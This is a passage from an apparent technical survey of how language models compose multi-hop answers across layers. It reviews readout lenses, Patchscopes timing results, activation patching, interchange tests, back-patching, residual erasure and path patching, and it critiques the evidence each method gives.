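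Austin may be in the activations long before layer 20, in a form that the readout misses. The Jacobian lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it shows "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot". In another case, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a passage whose lines had a fixed width. The model broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have tracked their length, yet no number appeared among the lens's top three tokens anywhere in the prompt. When they instead asked the model for the line length, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the prompt.

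A value can also be readable without affecting the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and found "Spanish" in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the text or spot a sentence in another language. When they swapped the lens directions for Spanish and French, the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish and spotted the foreign sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

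Yang and colleagues found a similar gap. They nudged the activation in the direction that raises the entity recall score and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, it did so in 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts for the 7B, 13B and 70B models, compared with 50% for a randomly initialised network. The bridge was more readable in larger models, but by this measure they did not use it more often.

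Even if both timings are right, the order doesn't imply that the later result depends on the earlier one. The network might need ten layers to retrieve Texas and twenty to build a direct association between Dallas and Austin, without either computation using the other's result.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model resolves a chained question one hop after another, the intermediate answers should become readable in order, followed by the final answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on longer chains the final answer can become readable first.

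The study used two fairly small models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, and MQuAKE, a set of two- to four-hop questions that records every intermediate fact. The main analysis covers questions where the model answered both the full question and every hop correctly. This excludes the most obvious shortcuts, where a model answered the full question correctly without knowing one of the hops. It left 609 two-hop, 330 three-hop and 275 four-hop questions for Llama 3, and 233, 133 and 42 for GPT-J. The study ran Patchscopes three times on each question, with the setup Biran and colleagues had used for two-hop questions, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared.

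The table gives the mean first readable layer, before any filtering, of the first bridge at the subject token and of the final answer at the last token:

| Hops | Llama 3: first bridge | Llama 3: answer | GPT-J: first bridge | GPT-J: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appears 1.4 layers before the first bridge, although the network should need three bridges to reach it. At the last token alone, the order is completely reversed, with the answer appearing at mean layer 4.24, the third bridge at 6.08, the second at 13.18 and the first at 19.43.

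On average, the answer becomes readable before the first bridge in only one of the six comparisons in the table. This reversal doesn't occur on two-hop questions in either model, or at any length in GPT-J, though GPT-J has only 42 four-hop questions. Among individual Llama 3 questions where both entities were readable, the answer came strictly before the first bridge in 37% of 258 two-hop questions, 46% of 185 three-hop questions and 70% of 116 four-hop questions. The reversal is therefore fairly common even on two-hop questions, where the means show no reversal. The means and percentages may also cover different questions, since an entity that never becomes readable has no first layer to average.

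Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by a process they call probabilistic recall and extraction. In early layers, the MLPs retrieve many facts that fit the context, including some from later hops. They do this layer by layer at the subject token, and also at later tokens, where the accumulated context can bring up the final answer without any earlier bridge. Attention in deeper layers then selects the facts relevant to the answer. In this account, the early appearance of the answer is an "intuition-like" signal that can influence the final choice, and step-by-step retrieval is the most probable of several routes. If this is right, a model may answer a four-hop question correctly using far fewer than four dependent steps.

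One experiment tested whether the early signal matters by replacing single activations in a normal run with activations from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. The early signal therefore had its larger effect in GPT-J, the model whose means show no reversal, which doesn't fit well with the timing results. The intervention also replaces the whole activation, so it can't isolate the part that encodes the answer.

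The problem may instead be the readout. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce more or less random text from early layers, often containing common countries or cities that may happen to be the right entity. The measure is very sensitive to such accidents because it records the earliest hit. If each generated text had a 1% chance of naming the right entity by luck, three tries at each of Llama 3's 32 layers would produce at least one lucky hit in 62% of questions.

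One attempt to remove the noise kept only the 10% of generated texts that most resembled the question. Choosing that 10% across the whole dataset shrank the four-hop gap in Llama 3 from 1.37 layers (5.61 against 4.24) to 0.17 (5.93 against 5.76). Choosing it separately for each question left a gap of 0.78 (5.88 against 5.10). The answer still comes first in both cases. The filter may keep the wrong texts, because a question that asks for a country resembles any text about countries, so a guess of the right type can pass. The model's layers could also have completed part of the chain in the second run, after the patch.

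Neither explanation is established. Lucky hits would explain why the inversion grows with chain length if longer chains end more often in common entities such as countries, but this would need checking. Recall and extraction explains the growth more naturally. It also fits one of the paper's other results, that entities from later hops were less readable in the early layers when the model could answer each hop separately but failed the whole chain.

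### Intermediate values in larger models

Gurnee and colleagues looked at much larger models and found the expected order. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which takes three operations, and tracked the rank of 21, 42 and 49 in the Jacobian lens. All three values are absent for roughly the first third of the network. At about 71% of the network's depth, 21 reaches the first rank. The value 42 follows about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. They report that they found the same depths with activation patching.

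The order is evidence about the method, since the model could also have computed 8 + 34 + 7, which never produces 21. But the order depends on the rule for a hit. The three values climb the ranking together through the middle layers and separate only near the top, so a looser rule, such as a place in the top hundred, might put them at nearly the same layer.

They found similar sequences in other tasks. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared in the lens before "seven". For two-hop questions, they also tested the order by intervention. Swapping the direction for the bridge entity (spider for ant, in a question about the number of legs) took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the direction for the answer. This is stronger evidence than a lens reading, because swapping a value has an effect only if the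 model is using it.

This work doesn't contradict the inversion in Llama 3. Layer 4.24 of 32 is about 13% of the way through the network, and in the Claude models the Jacobian lens gives little except noise before about a third of the way, so an answer that appeared that early would have gone unnoticed. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't fully rule out that the lens fails at those depths even though readable content is present. The tasks also differ, because the model has to compute 42 from numbers in the prompt, whereas a four-hop answer may have a stored association with some words in the question.

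### What timing can establish

If a readout that adds no computational depth recovers the bridge at layer 10 more often than suitable controls do, then ten layers were enough to make the bridge available. But the bridge may already have been present at layer 7 in a form the readout could not detect. The first layer at which a readout succeeds is therefore only an upper bound on when the value became available.

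Failing to read a value does not show that it is absent, so a failed reading cannot establish which of two values came first. To conclude that the bridge came first, one must know that the answer was absent when the bridge appeared. Similarly, the inversion requires the first bridge to be absent from Llama 3 at layer 4.

Controls can make the estimate of the latest possible layer more trustworthy. The standard check for a probe is to shuffle the labels, so that every prompt about Dallas is labelled Ohio, for example, and retrain the probe. If it learns the false labels about as well as the true ones, its accuracy reflects its ability to memorise. Testing the probe on cities that were not in the training prompts guards against the same problem.

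The natural comparison for Patchscopes and the lenses is how often matched wrong entities appear at the same layer and position. Suppose the answer to a four-hop question is France. If Spain and Italy also appear around layer 4, the early reading of France is little evidence that the model has computed the answer by then. Yang and colleagues use the same principle when they replace "Superstition" with "Thriller", but they keep the entity fixed and change the prompt. The filters Liu and colleagues applied are a weaker test because they remove only off-topic texts.

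If the readout has no depth, as with the logit lens or a simple probe, the result can't come from a lookup in the decoder's own layers. Applying the same readout to the raw token vectors shows how much it can recover before the network has done anything. Publishing the full curve of ranks or accuracies by layer also helps, because reporting only the first layer where each result is readable hides how much the order of the results depends on the threshold.

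Even with all these controls, finding that the bridge clearly becomes readable before the answer would still be consistent with two computations that finish at different layers and never interact. Ruling that out requires intervening to change the bridge and checking whether the answer changes with it.

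## When an intermediate result is used by later layers

Patching can test whether an answer depends on an intermediate result. Researchers usually patch one token position at one layer, then run the remaining layers as normal. Repeating this at each layer shows over which layers the result matters.

### Patching one layer at a time

The procedure needs two prompts with different answers. The donor prompt supplies an activation, and the recipient prompt receives it.

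1. Run the donor prompt and store the residual stream $h'_{\ell,p}$ at every layer $\ell$ and position *p*.
2. Run the recipient prompt, but replace $h_{\ell,p}$ with $h'_{\ell,p}$ at a single layer and position.
3. Record how far the output moves towards the donor's answer.
4. Repeat for the next layer, and then for the next position.

A common score is the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the recipient's answer. The effect of a patch is the change in that score:

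$$\Delta(\ell,p) = s_{\text{patched at }\ell,p} - s_{\text{unpatched}}$$

An 80-layer model and a ten-token prompt require 800 patched runs.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, ran a sweep of this kind on the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their prompts asked for a sentence of a given length that ends in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Suppose the recipient prompt asks for 12 words and the donor prompt for 8. They kept only pairs where the model began both sentences with the same words, here the first seven, and cut off the 12-word sentence after those words. The next word should be "telescope" if the target is 8, and something else if the target is 12. They patched the token "-word", which follows the number in both prompts, and recorded the logit of "telescope".

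"-word" is the same token in both prompts, so its vector is identical until attention brings in the number. From about layer 4, the patch raised the logit of "telescope" sharply, so the length had reached "-word" by then. The effect lasted until layer 18, after which the logit dropped almost to its unpatched level. Above layer 18, the length may still be present at "-word", but later layers no longer use it there to produce the answer.

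Three attention heads in layer 18 appear to read the intermediate result. Their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length. Dunefsky and colleagues identified these heads by the size of what they write from "-word" into later tokens, which is weaker evidence than switching the heads off would provide.

The two prompts differ only in the number, so the sweep shows at least two dependent steps. One attention sublayer moves the length to "-word", and a later one reads it from there. The window between them is about 15 layers wide, but the length may just stay in the residual stream for most of those layers, so a window's width doesn't measure the number of steps.

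At some positions, the sweep shows only one end of the window. If the patched token differs between the prompts, as "Dallas" and "Oakland" do, patching it before layer 1 changes the question, so the sweep can't show when the network computed anything from that token. At the last token, a patch keeps working up to the final layer because the network's output comes from that position.

### Swapping Texas for California

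An interchange test replaces an intermediate result with a different one and checks whether the answer changes to match. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with one of California should change the answer to "Sacramento" if it depends on that intermediate result.

The swap has to leave the representation of Dallas unchanged. If we copied the whole activation from a question about Oakland, we would bring in Oakland as well as California, and a stored association between Oakland and Sacramento could then produce the new answer. Lindsey and colleagues avoided this by exchanging only the components that represented the state.

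The layer of the swap matters too. Suppose that a model has retrieved Texas at the "Dallas" token by layer 10, and that attention copies it to the last token in layers 15 to 18. With these invented layers, three mechanisms predict the following answers when we swap the state at the "Dallas" token:

| Layer of the swap | Lookup through Texas | Stored link from Dallas to Austin | Separate votes for "capital" and "Texas" |
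|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | unclear, because later layers still retrieve Texas | Austin | unclear, for the same reason |
| 12 | Sacramento | Austin | Sacramento |
| 20 | Austin | Austin | Austin |

The swap at layer 12 rules out a model that relies only on the stored link, but it can't distinguish a real lookup from added votes. One way to address this is to use random facts that appear only in the prompt, so the model has no learned associations to base votes on.

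*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) studies this in Ouro, a family of models that run the whole stack of layers four times on every token. Each pass is called a loop. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and Ouro-2.6B has 48. The prompts assign four people to four boxes and four colours to the boxes, then ask, for example, what colour is in Bob's box. The box is the intermediate result, or bridge, that links Bob to the colour.

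Mu and Wang did not swap the bridge itself. They swapped the queries at the last token, which are the vectors that determine what each attention head looks for at other positions. In each pair of prompts, the same person holds a different box. They took the queries from the donor's third loop and put them into the recipient's first loop, at every layer and head. The design gives each explanation its own colour, so that copying the donor's answer and looking up the donor's box in the recipient's scene lead to different results. The table shows how often the model ranked each colour first among the four, in percent of 600 scenes:

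| Colour chosen | 1.4B, unpatched | 1.4B, swapped | 2.6B, unpatched | 2.6B, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's own answer | 56.3 | 15.5 | 68.0 | 9.0 |
| Recipient's colour for the donor's box | 10.5 | 45.0 | 10.3 | 48.0 |
| Donor's answer | 15.3 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 8.2 |
| Recipient's colour on the line where the donor's answer stood | 17.8 | 26.2 | 10.2 | 34.8 |

After the swap, the most common result was that the models looked up the donor's box, as expected if they depend on the bridge, but this happened in fewer than half of the scenes. In the larger model, about a third of the answers followed the position of a line in the prompt instead of the identity of the box. On ordinary two-hop questions with supporting passages, the test found no dependence on the bridge. Ouro-2.6B followed the donor's bridge in 27.7% of 711 pairs, compared with 26.2% when the queries came from an unrelated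 question.

Swapping activations can also transfer intermediate results other than entities. Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama prompts with two random strings of equal length and replaced the activations at the closing mark of each string with those from a donor prompt with shorter strings. The model then ended a third string near the length of the donor's strings, almost as accurately as on the donor prompt. Neither prompt stated the length, so the model had to work it out before using it.

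### Back-patching

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked why models fail two-hop questions when they know both facts. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed questions it could answer without the song or without the word "performer", since those allow a shortcut. They then sampled successes, where the model got the full question and the first hop right, and failures, where it got each hop right separately but the full question wrong.

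"Hopping Too Late" used Patchscopes to find where models resolve each hop of queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", looking for the bridge entity (John Lennon) at "Imagine" and the answer (Yoko Ono) at "is". Among queries the models answered correctly, the bridge was readable in 46% to 75% of cases and the answer in 71% to 86%. In all six models, the bridge first became readable at an earlier layer, on average, than the answer.

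They also tested whether information has to travel from the subject token to the last token, by blocking the last token's attention to the subject token over seven consecutive layers and checking whether the model still gave the right answer. Either this test or one of two readouts detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of the questions the model had answered correctly, on average in the middle layers or somewhat earlier. These percentages don't show how often blocking alone changed the answer.

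Biran and colleagues concluded that the lower layers resolve the bridge and the upper layers use it for the second hop. The model might then fail if it resolves the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact that the second hop needs. They tested this idea with back-patching. They stored the activation from a source layer, reran the prompt, and inserted that activation at the same position in an earlier target layer, so that the model could process a late result with its early layers.

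| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable | Answer first readable | Failures repaired, patch at subject | Failures repaired, patch at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
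| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

The readable layers in the table are means over the successes. Most repairs came from patches into low target layers. Patches into high layers almost never worked, which is expected if the second hop needs several layers to run.

The comparison of successes and failures supports the idea less clearly. The bridge became readable later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, but earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. LLaMA 3 8B had the largest delay, three layers, and best fits the "too late" account. In its failures, the transfer to the last token began at layer 7.5 on average, but the bridge became readable only at layer 11.9. For failures, Biran and colleagues counted any change in the generated text as a sign of transfer, but for successes they required the answer to become wrong. The looser rule could make the transfer look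 earlier in failures.

### Did the second hop run out of layers?

A failure counts as repaired if any pair of source and target layers produces the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each pair independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, 496 tries would repair 39% of the failures. Neighbouring pairs do nearly the same thing, so there are far fewer independent tries than pairs. Repair rates also don't consistently rise with the number of pairs, since Pythia 6.9B has the fewest pairs and the highest rate. But Biran and colleagues don't report how many repairs to expect by chance. The same rule gave 100% on questions the models already answered correctly, which shows only that at least one pair for each question left the answer correct.

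A model that has learned both facts may also rank the right answer near the top already, so many disturbances could push it into first place. The natural control is to patch in an activation from a different question. Mu and Wang included this control in a second experiment, with Ouro. Every loop in Ouro uses the same weights, so they could fix the patch in advance instead of searching for a pair. They moved the third-loop queries at the last token into the first loop, at the same layers and heads.

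In the box scenes, this repaired 90% of the failures in Ouro-1.4B and 97% in Ouro-2.6B. Queries from another question repaired 24% and 21%, about what guessing among four colours would give. The question's own queries had a much smaller advantage on ordinary questions, where they repaired 34% of the failures in Ouro-2.6B, compared with 19% for another question's queries, and 7% compared with 6% in Ouro-1.4B. When Mu and Wang patched only the top quarter of the layers in Ouro-2.6B, the rates rose to 63% and 33%. Biran and colleagues required the model to generate the right answer, which is harder to do by accident than picking the best of four candidates. But Mu and Wang's result shows that a large part of a repair rate can have nothing to do with the question.

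In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) always moved activations in LLaMA 2 7B from layer 15 to layer 8, and trained a classifier to choose the positions. On 1,024 two-hop questions, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 23.6%, compared with 27.4% for written reasoning. The gain equals about 6% of the questions the model had failed, far below the 41% or 42% that Biran and colleagues report for the same model. The two figures measure different things, though. Many of the failures in the newer test probably involve facts the model doesn't know, which patching can't supply. The classifier also selected almost every position, so the method came close to running layers 8 to 15 twice on the whole prompt.

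The best evidence that depth can be the problem comes from a small model with known training data. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities and on 273,600 two-hop questions that left out 5% of the facts. After long training, the model answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly if both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions, and got more than 80% right if only the second fact had appeared in them. If the model had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near zero.

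They located the two hops with three interventions:

- A readout suggested that the bridge is in place at layer 5, at the token for the first relation. They replaced this activation with one for the same entity from a different fact, and the trained model still answered correctly. Random noise at the same place lowered accuracy, so the model was not ignoring the position.
- They blocked attention from the second relation to the first over three layers at a time. Blocking the lower layers had almost no effect on two-hop questions, but blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero.
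- For single facts, they blocked attention from the relation to the entity, and the pattern was the reverse. Blocking the lower layers did serious damage, while blocking layers 6 to 8 did little.

The model therefore looks up a single fact in its lower layers but performs the second hop in layers 6 to 8, which never learned the facts that appeared in training only on their own, outside two-hop questions. EleutherAI's finding that a model must learn each fact twice is consistent with this. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, the model correctly answered 97% of questions in which only the second fact was missing from the two-hop training.

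This model had enough layers for the second hop, but the layers that performed it held the wrong facts, so adding layers alone would not have solved the problem. Ouro suggests that reusing the same layers also helps pretrained models. Between the first and third loops, accuracy on the box questions rose from 58% to 94% in the smaller model and from 65% to 99.5% in the larger one, while accuracy on one-hop questions rose by at most 3.5 points.

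Liu and colleagues, who found the inversion of layer order in Llama 3, explain two-hop failures differently. They propose that the model recalls too little in the early layers or fails to select the right fact later. If so, a back-patch might help by strengthening early recall, even if no hop has to wait for another. The success of patches into low layers also fits this explanation. *Patchscopes* (2024) likewise reported that patches into low and middle layers (6 to 16) worked best in Vicuna 13B, but only 46 of its 1,104 questions met the conditions for the test.

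The repair rates of 32% to 66% therefore don't measure the share of failures caused by a lack of depth. Many tries make them too high, and a mismatch between layers could make them too low. In Zhang and colleagues' ordinary model, the layer-5 vector for a bridge entity had a cosine similarity of about zero with the layer-1 vector for the same entity. Early layers may be unable to process a vector from a later layer even when they hold the missing fact.

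### Erasing one token at a time

Another way to date the use of information is to destroy it. Csordás and colleagues call their version residual erasure. At one layer and one position, they replace the residual stream with an average:

$$h_{\ell,p} \leftarrow \tilde h_\ell$$

Here $\tilde h_\ell$ is the mean of the residual stream at layer $\ell$ over many tokens from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It looks roughly like a typical activation but contains nothing specific to the token. The recorded effect is the largest change in the output probabilities over the answer tokens. After the last layer at which erasing a token still changes the output, the network no longer needs anything from that position.

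If the network calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 from left to right, it does not need the 7 until it has computed 42. Erasing the 7 should therefore still damage the answer at layers where erasing the 4 no longer does.

Csordás and colleagues did not find this pattern on their arithmetic examples in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Every token mattered until about the middle of the network, whatever its place in the calculation, and none mattered after that. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but they also used the same number for early and late steps. The results were less regular on a two-hop question, but the second half of the Llama models again did little with the input tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models do not compose intermediate results.

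This goes further than the experiment supports. Erasure shows when information has left a position, not when the network uses it in a calculation. Attention could copy the 4, the 17, the 2 and the 7 to the last token by mid-network, and later MLPs could then process them there in order. The published plots also cover individual examples, so they can't show how often the pattern holds. Gurnee and colleagues found ordered results in Claude Opus 4.5, which may be because the models differ or only because the study tracked intermediate values instead of input tokens.

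The architecture doesn't make this pattern inevitable. Csordás and colleagues also trained a standard transformer and MoEUT, whose layers share weights, from scratch on the arithmetic part of DeepMind Math, a collection of generated exercises. In these models, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers, and the effect was stronger in MoEUT.

The standard transformer also used significantly more layers when it was trained to predict only the answers. When it had to predict the questions too, which are mostly unpredictable, it left its second half largely unused, much like the Llama models. On longer multiplications and divisions than those in training, answer-only training raised the standard transformer's accuracy from 41% to 48%, and MoEUT's from 36% to 63%. Fine-tuning an existing model had much less effect. After 10,000 further training steps on the same kind of arithmetic, Llama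 3.2 3B changed only in how it handled the last one or two tokens before the answer. The comparison rests on four examples that the researchers inspected by hand, so it shows that trained networks can stagger their computation over layers, but not how reliably they do it.

### Limits of these interventions

Patching may put a network in a state that it would never reach by itself, and that, rather than the missing information, may cause the damage. Mu and Wang provide a clear case in Ouro-2.6B. For the two relevant fact lines, they kept the attention values (the content that attention passes on) fixed after the first loop. The keys (which queries match against) and everything else ran normally in the later loops. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell well below its first-loop level, and accuracy on one type of one-hop question fell by 40 points.

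The old values can't have lacked the necessary information, because the first loop answers one-hop questions almost perfectly with them. Freezing only the values erased the whole gain from looping and lowered accuracy further. When Mu and Wang also froze the keys, so that keys and values matched again, 41% of the gain survived. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the mismatch between keys and values. Patching in states from other questions and making interventions of the same size at irrelevant positions help detect such effects, but neither control can show that a patched state is natural.

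The measured damage can also be too small, because the model may compensate for the erasure. If we erase Texas at layer 12, a later layer may retrieve it again from "Dallas", or another component that normally contributes little may supply the answer. Researchers call this self-repair, and a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues calls it the hydra effect. Suppose a component adds 3 to the logit of "Austin", and other components add 2 more than usual when we remove it. The measured effect is then 1, although the component normally contributes 3. A weak effect from erasure is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use a value, and the last layer at which a token matters may be later than the sweep suggests.

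Self-repair makes an interchange test ambiguous only when the answer doesn't change. If we insert California and the model still answers "Austin", later layers may have restored Texas, or they may not use the intermediate result. If it answers "Sacramento", the inserted value changed the answer despite any repair.

Like ordered readouts, ordered windows don't prove dependence. They would also appear if the model read "Dallas" up to layer 12 and "capital" up to layer 20, and each contributed to the answer independently. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by blocking attention, which shows that the second relation depends on information from the position of the bridge entity. But their patch always inserted the same entity, so the correct answer never changed. A stronger test would insert a different entity and check that the answer changes to match.

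Showing that the answer depends on the bridge through a particular later state requires one more step. After swapping Texas for California at layer 12, we can check whether the activation at the last token, say at layer 25, now favours Sacramento. We then restore that activation to its original value and see whether the output returns to "Austin". If it does, the effect of the swap passes through that activation. The effect could still travel from layer 12 to layer 25 through a long chain of components or in a single jump along the residual stream, and distinguishing these requires patching the connections between components one by one.

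## How long the causal paths to the answer are

Swapping a value at layer 12 and restoring it at layer 25 can show that information travelled between the two layers, but not how many components worked on it along the way. To count them, researchers split a network into paths. A path is a sequence of sublayers in which each one uses what the previous one wrote to the residual stream, and its length is the number of sublayers in it. Used serial depth is the length of the longest path that the answer relies on. It is hard to measure because it is hard to find out which paths the answer relies on.

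### Expanding a network into paths

Take a network with an input $x$ and two sublayers, $f_1$ and $f_2$:

$$y = x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))$$

If $f_2$ were linear, the last term would split into $f_2(x) + f_2(f_1(x))$, and the output would be a sum of four terms, one for each path. The path for $x$ has length 0, those for $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ have length 1, and the one for $f_2(f_1(x))$ has length 2. Real sublayers aren't linear, so the output doesn't split exactly into these terms, but the input can still affect the output through each path.

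An 80-layer transformer has 160 sublayers and $2^{160}$ paths, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$, even if we ignore movement between token positions. Each path goes either through a sublayer or around it, so the lengths are distributed like the number of heads in 160 coin tosses. The mean is 80, and about 95% of the paths go through between 68 and 92 sublayers. These figures are the same for every 80-layer transformer, trained or not, so we can't learn anything about a particular model from them unless we weight each path by how much it affects the answer.

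Weighting can move the mean a long way. Suppose that every sublayer passes on a tenth as much signal as the connection around it. A path through $k$ sublayers then has weight $0.1^k$. With $n$ sublayers that each pass on a fraction $w$, the weighted mean length is

$$\bar{k} = n\,\frac{w}{1+w} = 160 \times \frac{0.1}{1.1} \approx 14.5$$

### The paths that carry the gradient

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured such weights in image classifiers, which used residual connections before transformers existed. Their main network had 110 layers, most of them grouped into 54 modules, each with a residual connection around it. They sampled paths of each length and measured how much gradient reached the input along them. The gradient measures how sensitive the network's error is to small changes, and training uses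 it to adjust the network's parameters.

The gradient along a single path shrank roughly exponentially with the path's length. Veit and colleagues multiplied this gradient by the number of paths of each length and found that almost all the total came from paths of 5 to 17 modules. These are only 0.45% of all paths, and more than 95% have 19 to 35 modules. If each module passes on about a quarter of the gradient, the formula above gives nearly the same range, with a mean of 10.8 modules.

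They then retrained the network with a random 23 of the 54 modules active in each training step, so no path in any step was longer than 23 modules. The error rate was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%. This shows that the network can be trained without the long paths. It doesn't show which paths a finished network uses to classify a particular image, because the gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to a path, not whether the answer relies on it.

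Short paths may not stay dominant during training either. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, argue that the paths that matter are mostly shorter than half the network's depth at the start of training and get longer as it proceeds. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) reports that a 14-layer image network with ten parallel branches per module had an error of 6.42%, against 6.37% for a 110-layer network with as many weights. This is evidence about task depth, since classifying these images evidently doesn't take 110 layers in a row, but the 110-layer network might still use many of its layers.

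### Mean, longest and minimum sufficient length

A small example shows how researchers compute path lengths from weighted connections. An output $y$ takes 0.2 of its input directly from $x$, 0.3 from a component $a$ and 0.5 from a component $b$. Component $b$ takes 0.8 of its input from $a$ and 0.2 from $x$, and $a$ takes all of its input from $x$. A path's weight is the product of the weights of its links. In graphs like this, researchers usually measure a path's length by counting its links, which gives one more than the number of components between $x$ and $y$.

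| Path | Links | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| x → y | 1 | 0.2 |
| x → a → y | 2 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 |
| x → b → y | 2 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| x → a → b → y | 3 | 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

Paths with one, two and three links have weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the weighted mean length is 2.2 links. The longest path has three links.

Nobody could list the paths of a real network this way, but matrix powers give the same totals. Put the weights into a matrix $A$, with rows for targets and columns for sources, both in the order $x, a, b, y$:

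$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry of $A^k$ in row $y$ and column $x$ is the total weight of all paths with $k$ links. It is 0.2 for $A$, 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 for $A^2$ and 0.4 for $A^3$. Higher powers are zero because the graph has no longer path. The mean length is

$$\frac{\sum_k k\,[A^k]_{yx}}{\sum_k [A^k]_{yx}} = \frac{1 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.4 + 3 \times 0.4}{1} = 2.2$$

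Real contributions can also be negative. Suppose the direct path adds 1 to the output, a two-link path adds 2, and a three-link path subtracts 2. The total is 1, as if only the direct path existed, and the formula gives a mean length of −1. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values, or by setting negative weights to zero, and then scaling each component's inputs to sum to 1. With absolute values, the shares are again 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the mean is 2.2. With negative weights set to zero, the three-link path disappears and the mean is 1.7. Neither method shows that two large contributions cancelled.

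Measuring the longest path also requires a convention for which connections count. Almost every possible connection in a trained network has some small weight, so without a threshold the longest path is as long as the architecture allows.

A more demanding measure is the minimum sufficient path length, the smallest $k$ for which the model still gives its answer after we remove every path longer than $k$. It comes closest to used serial depth because it depends on which paths are necessary for the answer, not on how much weight each path has. A path with 5% of the weight could decide between Austin and Houston. But if a shortcut can produce the answer by itself, the minimum sufficient length is the length of the shortcut, even when the model also computes a longer path.

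### Patching one connection at a time

Weights like those in the example are estimates until an intervention confirms them. Patching at a single layer changes everything downstream of it, so it can't separate a direct connection from a roundabout one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for this purpose. They studied GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". To test whether one attention head, the sender, directly affects another, the receiver, they proceeded as follows:

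1. Run the original sentence, and run a second one with the same structure but three unrelated names. Store the output of every head.
2. Rerun the original sentence with the sender's output from the second one. Hold the other heads at their original outputs, so that the change reaches the receiver only along the residual stream or through MLPs. Record the receiver's new input.
3. Run the original sentence again with that input to the receiver, and let all later layers respond.
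4. Measure how far the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" falls.

They started with the heads that directly affect the output, then looked for the heads that affect those, and worked backwards. The longest chain in the resulting circuit has four heads:

1. At "went", the word after the first "John", a previous-token head records that "John" came just before.
2. At the second "John", an induction head finds this record and writes a signal about where the first "John" stands.
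3. At the last word, "to", an S-inhibition head (S stands for the subject, John) picks up the signal and passes it to the heads in the next step.
4. A name-mover head uses the signal to avoid both occurrences of "John", attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output.

The circuit also has paths shorter than this chain. Some heads at the second "John" attend directly to the first, which makes a chain of three heads, and the name "Mary" itself passes through only one head. The circuit has 26 heads, but most of them work in parallel with others of the same kind.

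The count of four includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues didn't intervene on MLPs, so any link between two heads may contain further steps. Without the MLPs after the first layer, the model couldn't do the task. The model may also have routes that the circuit lacks. When everything outside the circuit was set to average values, the remaining heads kept 87% of the gap between the two logits. But when the researchers searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found differences of up to 3.09 logits, almost as much as the original gap of 3.56.

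### Deduction in newer models

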